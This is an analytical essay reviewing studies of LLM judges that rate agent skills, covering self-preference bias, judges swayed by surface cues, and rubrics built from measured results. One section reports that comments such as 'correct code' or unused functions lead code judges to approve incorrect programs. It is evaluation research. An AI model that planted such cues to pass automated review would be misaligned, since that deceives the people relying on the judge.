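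Second, the comparison mixes skills for different jobs. A skill's lift depends on how hard its tasks are without help and on which harnesses ran it. The average lift was 0.36 in OpenCode and 0.09 in Terminus-2, and not every skill ran in every harness. These differences would partly hide any relationship between a skill's text and its usefulness. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing skills only within the same target and domain.

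The judges were also old by 2026 standards. The three that Kevin and colleagues name are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small in-house model. The study is good evidence that a company shouldn't rely on this kind of score to decide which skills to install, but weaker evidence that a better judge couldn't tell which skills are more useful.

### Text scores that do track results

Results from Zhong and colleagues are more favorable to judges. They paired six models with four skill-writing methods, and one agent tried the skills from all 24 combinations on the same 100 task instances. The judge, GPT-5-mini, based its executability score on whether a skill was complete, precise, consistent and usable beyond a single case.

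Across the 24 combinations, executability correlates with the pass rate at about 0.46. This correlation is not visible in the method averages, which ranked in opposite orders on text and results. Some of it arises because the weakest writer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, produced skills that scored poorly on both measures. But among skills by the same model, the method with the higher executability score also had the higher pass rate in 22 of 36 comparisons, or 61%. The correlation is imprecise with so few combinations (the 95% interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.73 even if we treat them as independent), but it suggests the judge is somewhat better than chance.

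The same score misses the largest difference in the data:

| Skills | Executability | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 53.0 | 74.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, one-shot | 51.5 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, teacher feedback | 56.7 | 34.8% |

Someone choosing by executability would take Sonnet's skills over the human-written ones and pass fewer than half as many tasks. The human-written skills had an advantage, because Zhong and colleagues kept only task instances that an agent had solved at least once using those skills. This makes the comparison less fair, but it can't account for all of the 40-point gap.

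One of their cases suggests how a text score can go wrong. The task was to find the earthquake farthest from the boundary of a tectonic plate. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a skill that hard-coded the plate name, the data column and the map projection. It covered more of the key points on the judge's checklist than Sonnet's skill, but it failed when a new instance involved another plate or needed another projection. Sonnet's skill had the agent try several possible column names, so it could adapt.

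*SkillEval* provides the strongest evidence that a skill's text can reveal its usefulness. It scores skills using a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, rather than asking for the model's opinion. The method starts with pairs of skills that differ mainly in one quality, such as whether they cover common failures, and records Qwen3.5-9B's activations as it processes each skill. The average difference in activations between the stronger and weaker skills gives a direction in the space of these numbers. A new skill's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction.

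The researchers compared these scores with the change in pass rate when Codex, running GPT-5.5, used the skills on tasks from Li and colleagues' SkillsBench benchmark. For five qualities, including technical detail, clear inputs and outputs, and awareness of failures, the correlation was between 0.779 and 0.787. That corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of nearly 80%, compared with 46.4% for GPT-5.4.

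The SkillEval comparison seems to include skills chosen as weaker versions of good ones, which would explain why the result is so different. It is much easier to tell a deficient skill from a sound one than to rank five sincere attempts at the same job. The five correlations are also nearly identical, although the qualities are supposed to be distinct, which suggests that all five scores reflect the same broad difference between stronger and weaker documents.

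Still, the result shows that a skill's text can contain information about its usefulness, and that even a small model's activations reflect it. GPT-5.4 may therefore have had enough information to judge the pairs well but used it badly. It did much better on the same pairs when given a rubric, which also suggests this.

### Newer judges and human readers

No one appears to have published a repeat of the pairwise test with a newer judge. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and much stronger models were available by December. It is unknown whether they would still choose the worse spreadsheet skills.

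A stronger judge might not solve the whole problem, because the right answer can depend on which agent uses the skill. Cheng and colleagues tested the same skills with nine combinations of model and harness. On 36.78% of tasks (32 of 87), the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. They found that a recommended procedure can become a burden when an agent has difficulty carrying it out or adapting it. The judge in the test by Huang and colleagues had information about the domain but not about which model would use the skill, and some of its errors may come from that gap. Telling the judge which agent will use the skill, and what that agent has difficulty doing, would be easy to try.

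Huang and colleagues tested no human readers, though they describe GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for one. We can't infer from GPT-5.4's accuracy how well a spreadsheet expert or an experienced programmer would do on the same pairs. An expert might notice a wrong assumption about a tool where a general-purpose model would accept it, or might be just as impressed by a tidy document.

Download counts give an indirect view of what people choose. Ying and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate, out of 5, the work agents produced with widely downloaded skills. For presentations, three of the six skills had a lower average score than no skill, two of them by only 0.01 and 0.02 points. For posters, three of the four did worse than no skill, by 0.04 to 0.28 points. These results suggest that popularity is a poor guide to usefulness. But people often download a skill because it is well known or easy to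 find, without reading it closely, so the counts can't show how well a careful human reader would judge.

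## Is fluent writing what misleads the judge?

Huang and colleagues published in full the skills that Gemini Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 wrote for GPT-5.4 to use on SpreadsheetBench. Flash-Lite's raised its score by 14.7 points and its own by 4.3, although the two cover much of the same ground:

| Problem | Flash-Lite's advice (+14.7) | GPT-5.4's advice (+4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | Calculate the result in Python and write the final value | Work out whether the task calls for formulas or values |
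| Finding the right cells | Search for the column headers, never use fixed cell references | Use headers and labels, don't rely on fixed coordinates |
| Deleting rows | Work from the bottom up, so that the remaining rows keep their positions | Keep changes inside the intended area |
| Checking the result | Compare the saved output with the expected logic | Reopen the file and check the target cells |

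The advice about formulas probably matters most. Excel calculates a formula as soon as someone types it, but in this benchmark the agent edits the file with a Python script, and no spreadsheet program is running. If the script writes =SUM(B2:B40) into a cell, the cell holds the formula but no total, so a test that checks for the right number can fail. Flash-Lite's advice includes a warning about this problem and the remedy.

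GPT-5.4's procedure nearly covers the same point. One of its steps, "resolve the contract before coding", has the agent establish exactly what the task requires, including whether the answer should be a formula or a value. But an agent that settles on a formula can follow every later step, reopen the file, find the formula in the right place, and still fail the test.

The agent's logs support this explanation. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, when given a skill, often switched from writing formulas as its final answer to computing the values in Python. It could already do both, and the skill changed which one it used.

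Huang and colleagues say the weaker skill lacks warnings about formulas, row deletion and fixed cell references. They are wrong about the last, since GPT-5.4 also told the agent not to rely on fixed coordinates. That leaves formulas and row deletion, and nobody has tested the two separately.

It is easy to see why a reader might prefer GPT-5.4's skill anyway. Its eight steps follow the job from start to finish, and each is good practice for almost any spreadsheet. A capable agent probably does most of them without being reminded, though, which would explain why the skill helped less. (Some real users would want live formulas, but that is a question about the benchmark, not the judge.)

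Huang and colleagues never measured fluency. They write that the skill that "reads better" often performs worse, but their only evidence of which reads better is the judge's choice. They had no people rate the writing and calculated no readability scores. They also don't report which of these two skills the judge chose without a rubric. The writing in Flash-Lite's skill isn't especially plain either, with warnings about the "Formula Injection Fallacy" and "Context-Agnostic Recycling".

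The judge's mistakes could have other causes. It might prefer general advice to local detail, lack information about how the software behaves, or favour text that resembles its own.

### Surface polish

Since 2023, researchers have known that LLM judges can be swayed by an answer's length and by whether it comes first or second. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested superficial changes to computer programs. They took 2,000 programs that people had submitted to a coding contest, half of them correct, and asked six models whether each one was correct. They then made changes that had no effect on what the programs did. These are some of the results for Python:

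| Change | Judge | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment reading "correct code" | GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 63.1% → 51.0% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | GPT-4o | 84.7% → 87.3% | 63.1% → 55.4% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | GPT-4o | 84.7% → 60.5% | 63.1% → 82.5% |
| Eight functions that the program never uses | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 89.3% | 63.5% → 46.7% |

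Three of these changes made the judge approve more programs, both correct and incorrect. Comments describing the wrong task made it approve fewer, and in Java they lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs by 26.7 points. Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the average shift on incorrect programs from 8.4 points to 4.1.

GPT-4o approved more programs when their variable names were random strings, even though such names make a program harder for a person to read. Moon and colleagues suggest that long names may look sophisticated to a judge. So a judge can respond to the surface of a text without preferring the version people would find more fluent.

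These judges are now old, and they gave verdicts on single programs instead of choosing between two documents. A more basic problem is that polish can explain the results for skills only if the less useful skills tended to be more polished, and nobody has shown that they were. If polish had nothing to do with usefulness, a judge that always chose the more polished skill would be right about half the time. To score 15.8% on the pairs with the widest gaps, a judge has to follow something that goes with lower gains in those pairs.

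The same reasoning makes length an unlikely cause. Every skill in the test had to fit within 3,000 characters. *SkillEval* also found that length barely helped distinguish strong skills from weak ones across six qualities. Ranking by length alone put a randomly chosen strong skill above a randomly chosen weak one about 54% of the time, compared with 87% for ranking by a model's internal activations. A judge that preferred long skills would therefore be close to guessing on that collection, rather than consistently wrong.

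### Does the form of a skill matter to the agent?

A judge that pays attention to layout is making a mistake only if layout doesn't affect how well the agent performs. To test whether it does, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite a spreadsheet skill from their strongest extractor as a numbered list, a bulleted list, a checklist and ordinary prose. A check confirmed that the rewrites kept the original content. Six target models then attempted the test tasks three times with each version.

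The researchers used a *Friedman test*, which ranks the four versions on each task and tests whether any version ranks consistently higher. They found no detectable effect of format for any target. The p-values, which give the probability of differences at least this large if format had no effect, ranged from 0.35 to 0.98. The test covered one skill in one domain, so it could have missed a small effect, but any effect was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

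Xu and Wu (2026), in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*, got a different result with longer skills. They took human-curated skills for 40 SkillsBench tasks and had GPT-5.4-mini attempt each task three times with several versions:

| Version | Length (tokens) | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,550 | 42.5% |
| A program keeps a subset of the original sentences | 3,566 | 44.2% |
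| A language model rewrites it as plain text | 2,785 | 37.5% |
| A language model rewrites it in a structured format | 2,981 | 29.2% |
| No skill | 0 | 26.7% |

The agent did little better with the structured rewrite than with no skill at all. The 95% intervals for the original (30.8% to 54.2%) and the structured rewrite (17.5% to 41.7%) overlap, but they are wide mainly because some tasks are much harder than others for both versions. A task-by-task comparison, which removes most of this variation, shows that the structured rewrite was 13.3 points worse, with an interval from 4.2 to 22.5. After Xu and Wu corrected for eight comparisons, the p-value was 0.08, so the drop is probably real but the evidence isn't conclusive.

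The design partly separates the effect of lost content from the effect of the new format. A language model first reduced each skill to a list of short instructions. A script then arranged that list either as plain text or in a structured format, with headings and labels for each instruction's kind, priority and operation. Scores fell 5.0 points from the original to the plain text, which could reflect lost details or changed wording. They fell another 8.3 points from the plain text to the structured format, although the instructions were identical.

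Xu and Wu attribute most of the loss to restating the skill, because a model can drop details whose use only becomes clear during the task. Their figures suggest that the format did at least as much damage. The effect of each step is uncertain on its own, and the interval for the format effect runs from a loss of 18.3 points to a gain of 0.8. Shortening alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since the agent did just as well when a program removed about a fifth of the text and left the remaining sentences unchanged.

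The two studies may not conflict. Huang and colleagues used short skills and familiar layouts, while Xu and Wu tested long skills with a label on every field, which a small model might find hard to follow. Rewriting can also help. In *SkillEval*, a language model revised a set of skills without feedback from the scoring system, and the agent's average score rose from 18.6% to 38.3%. Those skills may have had more room for improvement than the curated ones.

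These findings are all about the agent. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xu and Wu showed the different versions to a judge, so we can't tell from their results whether layout influences the judge's choice.

### General advice and local detail

The judge may have preferred general advice, which would explain the inversion if the more general skills were also less useful. The published pairs fit this idea. Huang and colleagues' other pair covers household tasks in ALFWorld. Gemini Pro's skill was to open closed containers and look inside, while GPT-5.4's more general skill was to find "the current bottleneck" and deal with the earliest unmet requirement. The agent gained 7.5 points with Gemini Pro's skill and 1.5 with GPT-5.4's.

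The instructions for writing skills encouraged this kind of abstraction. Huang and colleagues asked every extractor for patterns that were "maximally broad in coverage" and told it to make them more abstract each time it merged them. GPT-5.4 may have written vaguer skills because it followed these instructions more closely than the Gemini models did.

When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 what makes a good skill, without showing it any examples, one of its seven criteria was that the skill should apply broadly across tasks. None concerned how the agent's tools behave. This answer is consistent with a preference for general advice, though the criteria a model lists may not be the ones that determine its choices.

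In *What Should a Skill Remember?*, Xing, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need local detail because much of a skill's value lies in a few "operational anchors", such as the exact form of a command, a threshold, a file convention or a rule for recovering from an error. When a rewrite drops one of these, the agent has to rediscover it by trial and error. In their tests on SkillsBench, one style of rewrite, which focused on the order of steps, made the skills shorter, but the agent then used 14% more tokens doing the work. Token use measures the agent's effort, not whether it succeeded. They also found that different tasks depend on different kinds of detail.

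A detail helps only if the task calls for it. *SkillEval* tested one human-written spreadsheet skill on several tasks and found almost no improvement on some. The skill's largest and smallest effects differed by 66.7 percentage points. Specific advice can also be wrong or too narrow, as with the earthquake skill that named one tectonic plate. A judge that always chose the more specific skill would therefore also make mistakes.

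Direct evidence is still missing because Huang and colleagues do not report how often the judge chose the more general skill when it had no rubric. The two published examples can't establish that it usually did, especially since the researchers picked them to illustrate the contrast.

### What the judge doesn't know about the environment

Flash-Lite's warning about formulas is valuable because of how this benchmark runs and grades its tasks. The judge knew only that the agent writes Python code to edit Excel files and must produce correct values in specific cells. A careful reader could have guessed that formulas might be a problem, but not known how often the agent would write them.

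The warning was in the text, so the judge didn't need prior knowledge of the fact, but it had to assess whether the warning was correct and how much weight to give it. This is hard to do from the text alone. The incorrect warning about millimetres in the 3D-scan task was just as specific and confidently worded.

GPT-5.4 may have been a particularly poor judge of the formula warning because the warning was against its own habit. As an agent, it often wrote formulas until a skill steered it away from them. If the same gap in its knowledge caused both the habit and the poor judgment, it would be most likely to underrate the advice that helped it most. This is speculation, but it could be tested by checking whether a model that rarely writes formulas rates the warning higher.

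Ignorance can't be the whole explanation. A judge that couldn't tell which skill was more useful would guess and be right about half the time. It would need some other preference to be wrong as often as GPT-5.4 was. GPT-5.4 also did much better on the same pairs when it had a rubric, although the rubric added no facts about Excel files or simulated kitchens.

### A preference for its own kind of writing

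In both published pairs, GPT-5.4 wrote the less useful skill, and GPT-5.4 was also the judge. Most of the 20 pairs at least 5 points apart follow a similar pattern:

| Authors of the two skills | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A GPT model and a Gemini or Qwen model | 15 | The GPT skill was worse in 12 and better in 3 |
| A Gemini model and a Qwen model | 5 | The Gemini skill was better in 4 and worse in 1 |

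A judge that always chose the GPT-written skill when there was one, and otherwise chose at random, would have an accuracy of about 27%. It would get 3 of the 15 pairs involving a GPT model right, and on average 2.5 of the other 5.

The same rule, always choosing the GPT-written skill, also fits the overall result. Of the 153 pairs with a gap above 0.5 points, 91 set a GPT model against another family, and the GPT skill was better in 39 of them. A judge following the rule would get those 39 right and, by guessing, about half of the other 62, for a total of about 70, or 46%. GPT-5.4 scored 46.4% overall and 15.8% on the widest gaps. Judging by authorship alone would therefore produce both the chance-level average and most of the inversion on the widest gaps.

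This is an inference from the table of gains, since Huang and colleagues do not break down the judge's votes by author. Any trait that GPT-written skills share, including abstract advice, would produce the same pattern. A preference for GPT-written skills also does not fully explain the inversion. A judge that always chose them would get only 3 of 19 pairs right if it also got all five Gemini–Qwen pairs wrong, which would happen about 3% of the time by chance.

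Recent evidence suggests that many judges favour their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

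All eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. With seven competing answers, that equals winning about 17 percentage points more head-to-head comparisons. The bias appeared with and without a rubric. It was slightly weaker when Ansari and colleagues revealed which model wrote each answer, so it doesn't depend on the judge seeing its own name.

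The answers in that study had no objective score, so it used the other models' opinions as the standard. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, also used human labels. It measured how much more a judge favoured a related model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same difference for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most of the pairings it tested.

The preference can extend to other models from the same family, which matters here because GPT-5.4-mini wrote half of the 12 less useful GPT skills. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) without letting any model judge its own text. An answer still received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its author's family than from the other judges. The effect was positive in all four families, and controlling for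 human opinions of quality did not reduce the effect.

Part of the reason seems to be familiarity. Awuni and colleagues found that the judges assigned tokens in text from their own model family about twice the probability they assigned tokens from other families. When the researchers added this probability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since familiar text may share other traits that the judge favors.

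The result also makes fluency harder to distinguish from self-preference. People usually call writing fluent when it is easy to follow. For a language model, the closest equivalent may be text that it can easily predict, which tends to include its own writing. GPT-5.4 could therefore have preferred skills that were fluent in this narrower sense, even if a human reader would have found Flash-Lite's just as fluent.

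Not every study finds a family bias. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five judges score two small models trained to coach dental hygiene students. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own family. But both small models were trained on examples from Claude Sonnet 5, which may have hidden much of each family's usual style. The researchers also note that no dental expert had graded the answers.

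A bigger difficulty is that the effect seems too small. Suppose a judge cannot otherwise tell skills apart, and self-preference makes each vote 7 to 17 percentage points more likely to go to a GPT-written skill. With nine independent votes per pair, the judge's expected accuracy on the 20 widest pairs is about 34% to 43%, which is below chance but well above 15.8%.

So either self-preference is much stronger for skills than for ordinary answers, or something else added to its effect. The obvious candidate is a preference for general advice, because the published GPT skills are more abstract as well as more familiar to the judge. These two preferences together seem a more likely explanation than fluent writing alone, although with so few pairs, chance could account for some of the difference.

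### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different results if researchers change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface polish | Add a confident introduction to one of two otherwise identical skills | The judge chooses the skill with the introduction |
| General advice | Replace specific instructions with general ones, keeping the style and length the same | The judge chooses the general version even when agents do worse with it |
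| Ignorance of the environment | Tell the judge how the agent's files are processed and checked | Accuracy rises sharply |
| Self-preference | Have judges from several families compare the same skills | Each judge gives its own family's skills more support than the other judges do |

*Bias in the Loop* (2026) uses a design much like the one for polish. It keeps two pieces of code identical and attaches a long note defending one of them, so any preference has to come from the note. Another useful test would be to rewrite every skill in one neutral voice while keeping all the instructions. If the judge's errors disappeared, wording would be the likely cause, and if they remained, the advice itself would be more likely. This test would require running the agents again on the rewritten skills, because Xu and Wu showed that a rewrite meant to preserve the instructions can still change how well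 they work.

Replacing GPT-5.4 with a Gemini judge would not settle the question, because a Gemini judge could score well by recognising a familiar style rather than by judging usefulness. Of the 20 widest pairs, 15 compare a Gemini model's skill with one from another family, and the Gemini skill was better in 13 of those. A judge that always favoured the Gemini skill in those 15 pairs, and guessed on the other five, would score about 78%.

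Awuni and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they compared how much a judge supported its own family with how much it supported the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly biased at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. When they compared different judges on the same answers, the two families showed almost exactly the same bias. A test on skills would also need to hold the answers fixed.

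A judge from another model family may still share some of GPT-5.4's preferences, because their training may overlap, as Ba and colleagues warn. If GPT, Gemini and Qwen judges all chose the less useful spreadsheet skills, self-preference would be a less likely explanation, but a shared preference for general advice could still be the cause.

The easiest check needs no new agent runs. Huang and colleagues could count how often GPT-5.4 chose the GPT-written skill in the roughly 91 pairs that compare a skill from a GPT model with one from another model family. If it chose the GPT-written skill about half the time, self-preference could not explain much of the failure. If it chose that skill nearly every time, the next step would be to find out whether the judge was responding to the wording or to the kind of advice that GPT models give.

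## How is a rubric built from measured results?

The simplest way to get criteria for a rubric is to ask a language model for them. The seven that GPT-5.4 gave Huang and colleagues form what they call the *plausibility rubric*:

| Criterion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Clarity | The wording is unambiguous |
| Completeness | The skill covers the full range of typical tasks |
| Conciseness | It has no unnecessary words |
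| Logical structure | The sections come in a sensible order |
| Formatting quality | It uses headings, lists and code blocks where they fit |
| Neutral tone | The phrasing is professional and unbiased |
| Generality | It applies to many tasks, not to a single example |

These are all reasonable things to want from a document, but no test results went into the list, so GPT-5.4 would have given the same one if every result had been reversed. The list reflects what the model already believes about good skills, and GPT-5.4 had done no better than chance when it judged by those beliefs. Using the list as a rubric might make the judge more consistent, but it can't correct wrong beliefs.

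Several criteria also barely distinguish one skill from another, because every extractor used the same template and length limit, and current models rarely write muddled or unprofessional prose. The two published spreadsheet skills, for example, are both orderly and neutral in tone. Generality probably distinguishes them best, but it favours the skill that helped less.

Huang and colleagues started with skills whose effect on the agent they had already measured, and looked for what the better ones had in common. A rubric is *outcome-grounded* if its criteria come from measured results or have passed a check against them.

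### From 17 pairs to seven dimensions

The rubric began with 17 pairs of skills, chosen because the two skills in each pair differed widely in measured gain. GPT-5.4 compared the two and listed the ways the more useful one was better.

At this stage the differences were specific to each pair. In the spreadsheet example, Flash-Lite's skill explains why a formula written by a script can fail, and GPT-5.4's doesn't. In the household example, Gemini Pro's skill warns that an agent can miss an object in a closed container if it only looks at the outside. Merging these two differences would remove the details about spreadsheets and containers and leave roughly the idea that the better skill explains why agents fail. Repeated merging left seven candidate dimensions, which Huang and colleagues call the *raw rubric*.

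GPT-5.4 was told which skill had done better before it made these comparisons, and it is easy to find reasons for a win after the fact. It also seems to have compared only the skills' texts, so it could have credited a win to a line that the agent ignored.

Two later projects draw their criteria from what agents did. *AdaPRA* (2026), a system for assessing data-science agents, has Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the log of an attempt, the files it produced and the agent's closing summary. Claude is also told whether the attempt ranked in the top or bottom quarter of attempts at the same task, so that success on an easy task isn't mistaken for good work. It then names behaviors that plausibly led to the result and quotes evidence for each. Another model call groups these behaviors into criteria that don't overlap. Of the 564 problems AdaPRA found, 344 (61%) were of a kind that only the log could reveal,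 while 235 of the 342 good behaviors (69%) could be confirmed from the files alone.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026) starts from a single skill. A strong model attempts a task with and without it, and a language model turns the differences in behavior into criteria. A judge then applies these criteria to a weaker model's attempts, again with and without the skill, to estimate how much of the skill the weaker model adopted. Adoption doesn't guarantee success, because the weaker model could score well by copying habits that didn't help the strong model pass.

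All three methods rely on a model's guess about which differences mattered. Huang and colleagues then checked the guesses against their results. For each dimension, a judge compared the two skills in each pair. The *better-rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge favored the skill with the higher Δ. A dimension unrelated to usefulness would have a better-rate of about 50%.

| Dimension | What a good skill does | Better-rate | Kept? |
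|---|---|---|---|
| Actionable specificity | Gives step-level instructions that name the domain's objects and tools | 66.0% | Yes |
| Failure mechanism encoding | Explains why agents fail, not just that they fail | 65.5% | Yes |
| High-risk action blacklist | Forbids specific harmful actions | 64.6% | Yes |
| Environment and tool semantics | Describes how tools and objects actually behave | 63.2% | No |
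| Boundary condition coverage | Deals with specific edge cases | 63.0% | No |
| Benchmark-aligned priorities | Addresses what the evaluation measures | 56.2% | No |
| Strategy switching conditions | Tells the agent when to change its approach | 47.5% | No |

The three retained dimensions form the *validated rubric*, which raised the judge's accuracy on the 151 pairs from 46.4% to 73.8%. None of the seven dimensions concerns formatting or tone, and actionable specificity conflicts with the generality that GPT-5.4 had recommended.

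Better-rates for the plausibility criteria would be useful, but Huang and colleagues did not publish them, so we can't rule out that clarity, for example, scored 60%.

They also don't explain how they chose the 17 pairs, which affects how general the dimensions are likely to be. If they took the pairs with the widest gaps in the three domains that the judge test probably covered, 16 of the 17 would come from SpreadsheetBench, and the rubric would mostly contain lessons about editing spreadsheets. But both published examples compare the best of a target's five skills with the worst. Those domains have 18 such pairs, six in each, so the 17 may have come from this more even list. However, some of the gaps in that list are under 2 points, too small for the measured order to be reliable.

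### What the three dimensions require

The lines below are invented examples from a skill for merging two customer lists. Each line in the middle column meets a dimension, and the line beside it fails it.

| Dimension | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mechanism encoding | "Postcodes lose their leading zero because the import reads them as numbers." | "Imported postcodes are often wrong." |
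| Actionable specificity | "Load the postcode column as text, then check that every entry has five characters." | "Clean the data carefully before merging." |
| High-risk action blacklist | "Never delete a duplicate customer before comparing the email addresses." | "Avoid risky changes to the data." |

An agent can't do much with the lines on the right, although they are all true and a reader might well approve of them. It learns that postcodes go wrong, but it has to work out for itself what to change and which changes are risky.

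A single line can meet all three dimensions: "Never import postcodes as numbers, because this removes leading zeros; load the column as text." The line also describes how the import tool behaves, one of the dimensions that Huang and colleagues dropped.

The judge applied the rubric to the two published pairs of skills. In the spreadsheet pair, it credited Flash-Lite's skill with all three dimensions and GPT-5.4's with none. In the household pair, it credited both skills with explaining failures and with actionable specificity, so they differed only on the blacklist. The researchers agree with the judge about which household skill is better, but apparently not about why. They fault the weaker skill for being too abstract to match the actions available to the agent, which sounds like a lack of the actionable specificity that the judge credited it with.

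### Would a different three have done as well?

Huang and colleagues don't state a rule for the cut in the paper. On their project page, they mention only that each of the three has a better-rate above 64%. They would have kept five with a threshold of 60%.

The lowest-scoring dimension they kept, the blacklist, has a rate of 64.6%, which is 1.4 points above the highest-scoring one they dropped, environment and tool semantics, at 63.2%. If the rates cover all 151 pairs, the difference is about two pairs. A single rate would have the same sampling error as the judge's accuracy, at least 4 points. The error is smaller for the difference between two dimensions judged on the same pairs, because their verdicts often agree. But even if the verdicts disagreed on only a tenth of the pairs, the error would be about 2.6 points, more than the 1.4-point difference.

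The actual error may be larger, because it is unclear how many pairs the rates cover. If they cover only the 17 pairs, the sampling error is about 12 points. The 66.0% rate can't be a simple share of the 17 pairs, since 11 pairs would be 64.7% and 12 would be 70.6%. It can't be a simple share of the 151 either, since 99 pairs would be 65.6% and 100 would be 66.2%. Perhaps the judge could call a tie, as it did on two dimensions of the household pair, and the researchers left ties out. The rates could also be averages over several votes.

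The data give no good reason to prefer the three kept dimensions to environment semantics or boundary conditions. The rates for these five dimensions run from 63.0% to 66.0%, and chance could easily produce that range if all five were equally good. With another set of skills, a different three might well score highest. There is a much better case for dropping strategy switching, because its rate is about 17 points below the lowest one kept. Benchmark-aligned priorities, at 56.2%, could reasonably be kept or dropped.

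This matters little if the only aim is a short rubric that works, but there are at least three reasons it matters more if someone reads the three dimensions as the causes of a skill's usefulness.

The dimensions overlap. Flash-Lite's warning about formulas explains a failure, gives a remedy and forbids an action, and all three depend on its description of how Excel files behave when no spreadsheet program is running. Environment semantics may matter as much to the agent as the dimensions that stayed in the rubric, but those dimensions already capture much of it.

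A better-rate also depends on whether the judge can recognise a quality when it reads the skill. A judge that has little information about how the benchmark grades its tasks could easily miss that the formula warning fits the evaluation. The low rate for benchmark-aligned priorities may therefore reflect the judge's limits more than what helps agents. This isn't a problem for building a rubric, because a criterion is useless if the judge can't apply it.

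Finally, some dimensions may reflect which model wrote a skill. GPT models wrote the less useful skill in most of the widest pairs. If Gemini and Qwen models tended to write "never" more often than GPT models, prohibitions would get a high better-rate even if agents ignored them. A trait that only distinguished other models' skills from GPT-written ones would have a better-rate of about 54% on all the pairs more than 0.5 points apart, but about 73% on the 20 widest. Authorship could therefore explain only a small part of a 65% rate in the full set, but all of it in the widest pairs.

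Huang and colleagues did not test the dimensions one at a time. Removing only the prohibitions from a skill and rerunning the agents, for example, would show whether the prohibitions matter.

### The same choice in psychological testing

In psychological testing, a question has *face validity* if it appears relevant to what the test is for. A test has *predictive validity* if its scores match an outcome measured later, called the *criterion*. *How do I develop a psychological test or questionnaire?* (Giesler and Fabry, 2026) gives the example of a medical admission test, with later academic performance as the criterion. A question can have either kind of validity without the other.

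*Empirical keying* selects questions by how well they predict outcomes. Researchers give a large set of questions to people whose outcomes they know, keep the questions that best distinguish high performers from low performers, and score future candidates on those. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a personality test from around 1940, was originally built this way. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly (2000) note in *Item Selection Counts* that the method can pick up subtle relationships that other methods might miss.

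The plausibility rubric relies on face validity. The validated rubric is closer to an empirical key, because each dimension has to pass a test based on the better-rate. It is more restricted than a true key because a language model had to think of each dimension and put it into words. The procedure would therefore miss a predictor that the model would not think to propose, such as whether a skill has an odd number of headings.

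People can also come up with similar criteria without data. Kevin and colleagues, for example, included error handling among their ten criteria, but they had no results showing that it deserved more weight than a professional tone.

Empirical keys are known to predict less well in the next group of people. Any sample contains some relationships that arise by chance, and choosing the strongest relationships picks up some of these along with the real ones. Hissbach, Klusmann and Hampe (2011) provide an example in *Dimensionality and predictive validity of the HAM-Nat*. They gave 334 first-year medical students in Hamburg a 52-question science test and checked two years later who had qualified for the first medical exam. They split the students at random into two groups of 167, chose questions using the first group, and tested the choice on the second. The figures are odds ratios, the factor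 by which the odds of success are multiplied for each step up in the score, so 1 would mean that the score does not predict success.

| Questions in the score | Group used to choose them | New group |
|---|---|---|
| All 52 | 2.23 | 1.80 |
| 33 chosen because they seemed to measure one underlying ability | 2.05 | 1.70 |
| 33 with the highest correlation with success | 3.02 | 1.67 |

The questions chosen for their link to success predicted it far better than the other questions in the first group, but slightly worse in the second. Part of this drop comes from how the two groups happened to be divided, because even the score on all 52 questions, which involved no selection, predicted less well in the second group. The rest comes from choosing questions whose link to success in the first group was due to chance.

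Starting with sensible questions can reduce the problem. Reiter-Palmon and Connelly used a questionnaire with 389 questions about students' lives to predict their college grades four years later. They built one key from questions that psychologists had picked for their relevance, and another from the same number of questions picked at random. When they built the keys by comparing the answers of the best and worst students, the relevant key's correlation with grades was 0.08 higher than the random key's in the sample used to build them. The gap was 0.22 in a new sample, where the random key lost much of its apparent value. For high-school grades, however, neither key lost much.

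That is mildly encouraging for the validated rubric, since each of its dimensions could plausibly help an agent. It would be more encouraging if someone had proposed the dimensions before seeing the results.

Huang and colleagues kept the three dimensions with the highest better-rates out of seven. This selection inflates the rates only slightly, so it should account for only a small drop on new skills. If the five leading dimensions are equally good, the best estimate for each is their average of 64.5%, about one point below the average of the three kept.

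The discovery step could inflate the rates further, because GPT-5.4 wrote the dimensions to describe pairs whose winners it had been given. Suppose the rates cover 151 pairs, including those 17, and the more useful skill won all 17 on a given dimension. An overall rate of about 65% would then mean about 61% on the other 134 pairs. That is still above chance, but many of those pairs involve the same skills, so they aren't really new evidence. If the rates cover only the 17 pairs, there was no independent check.

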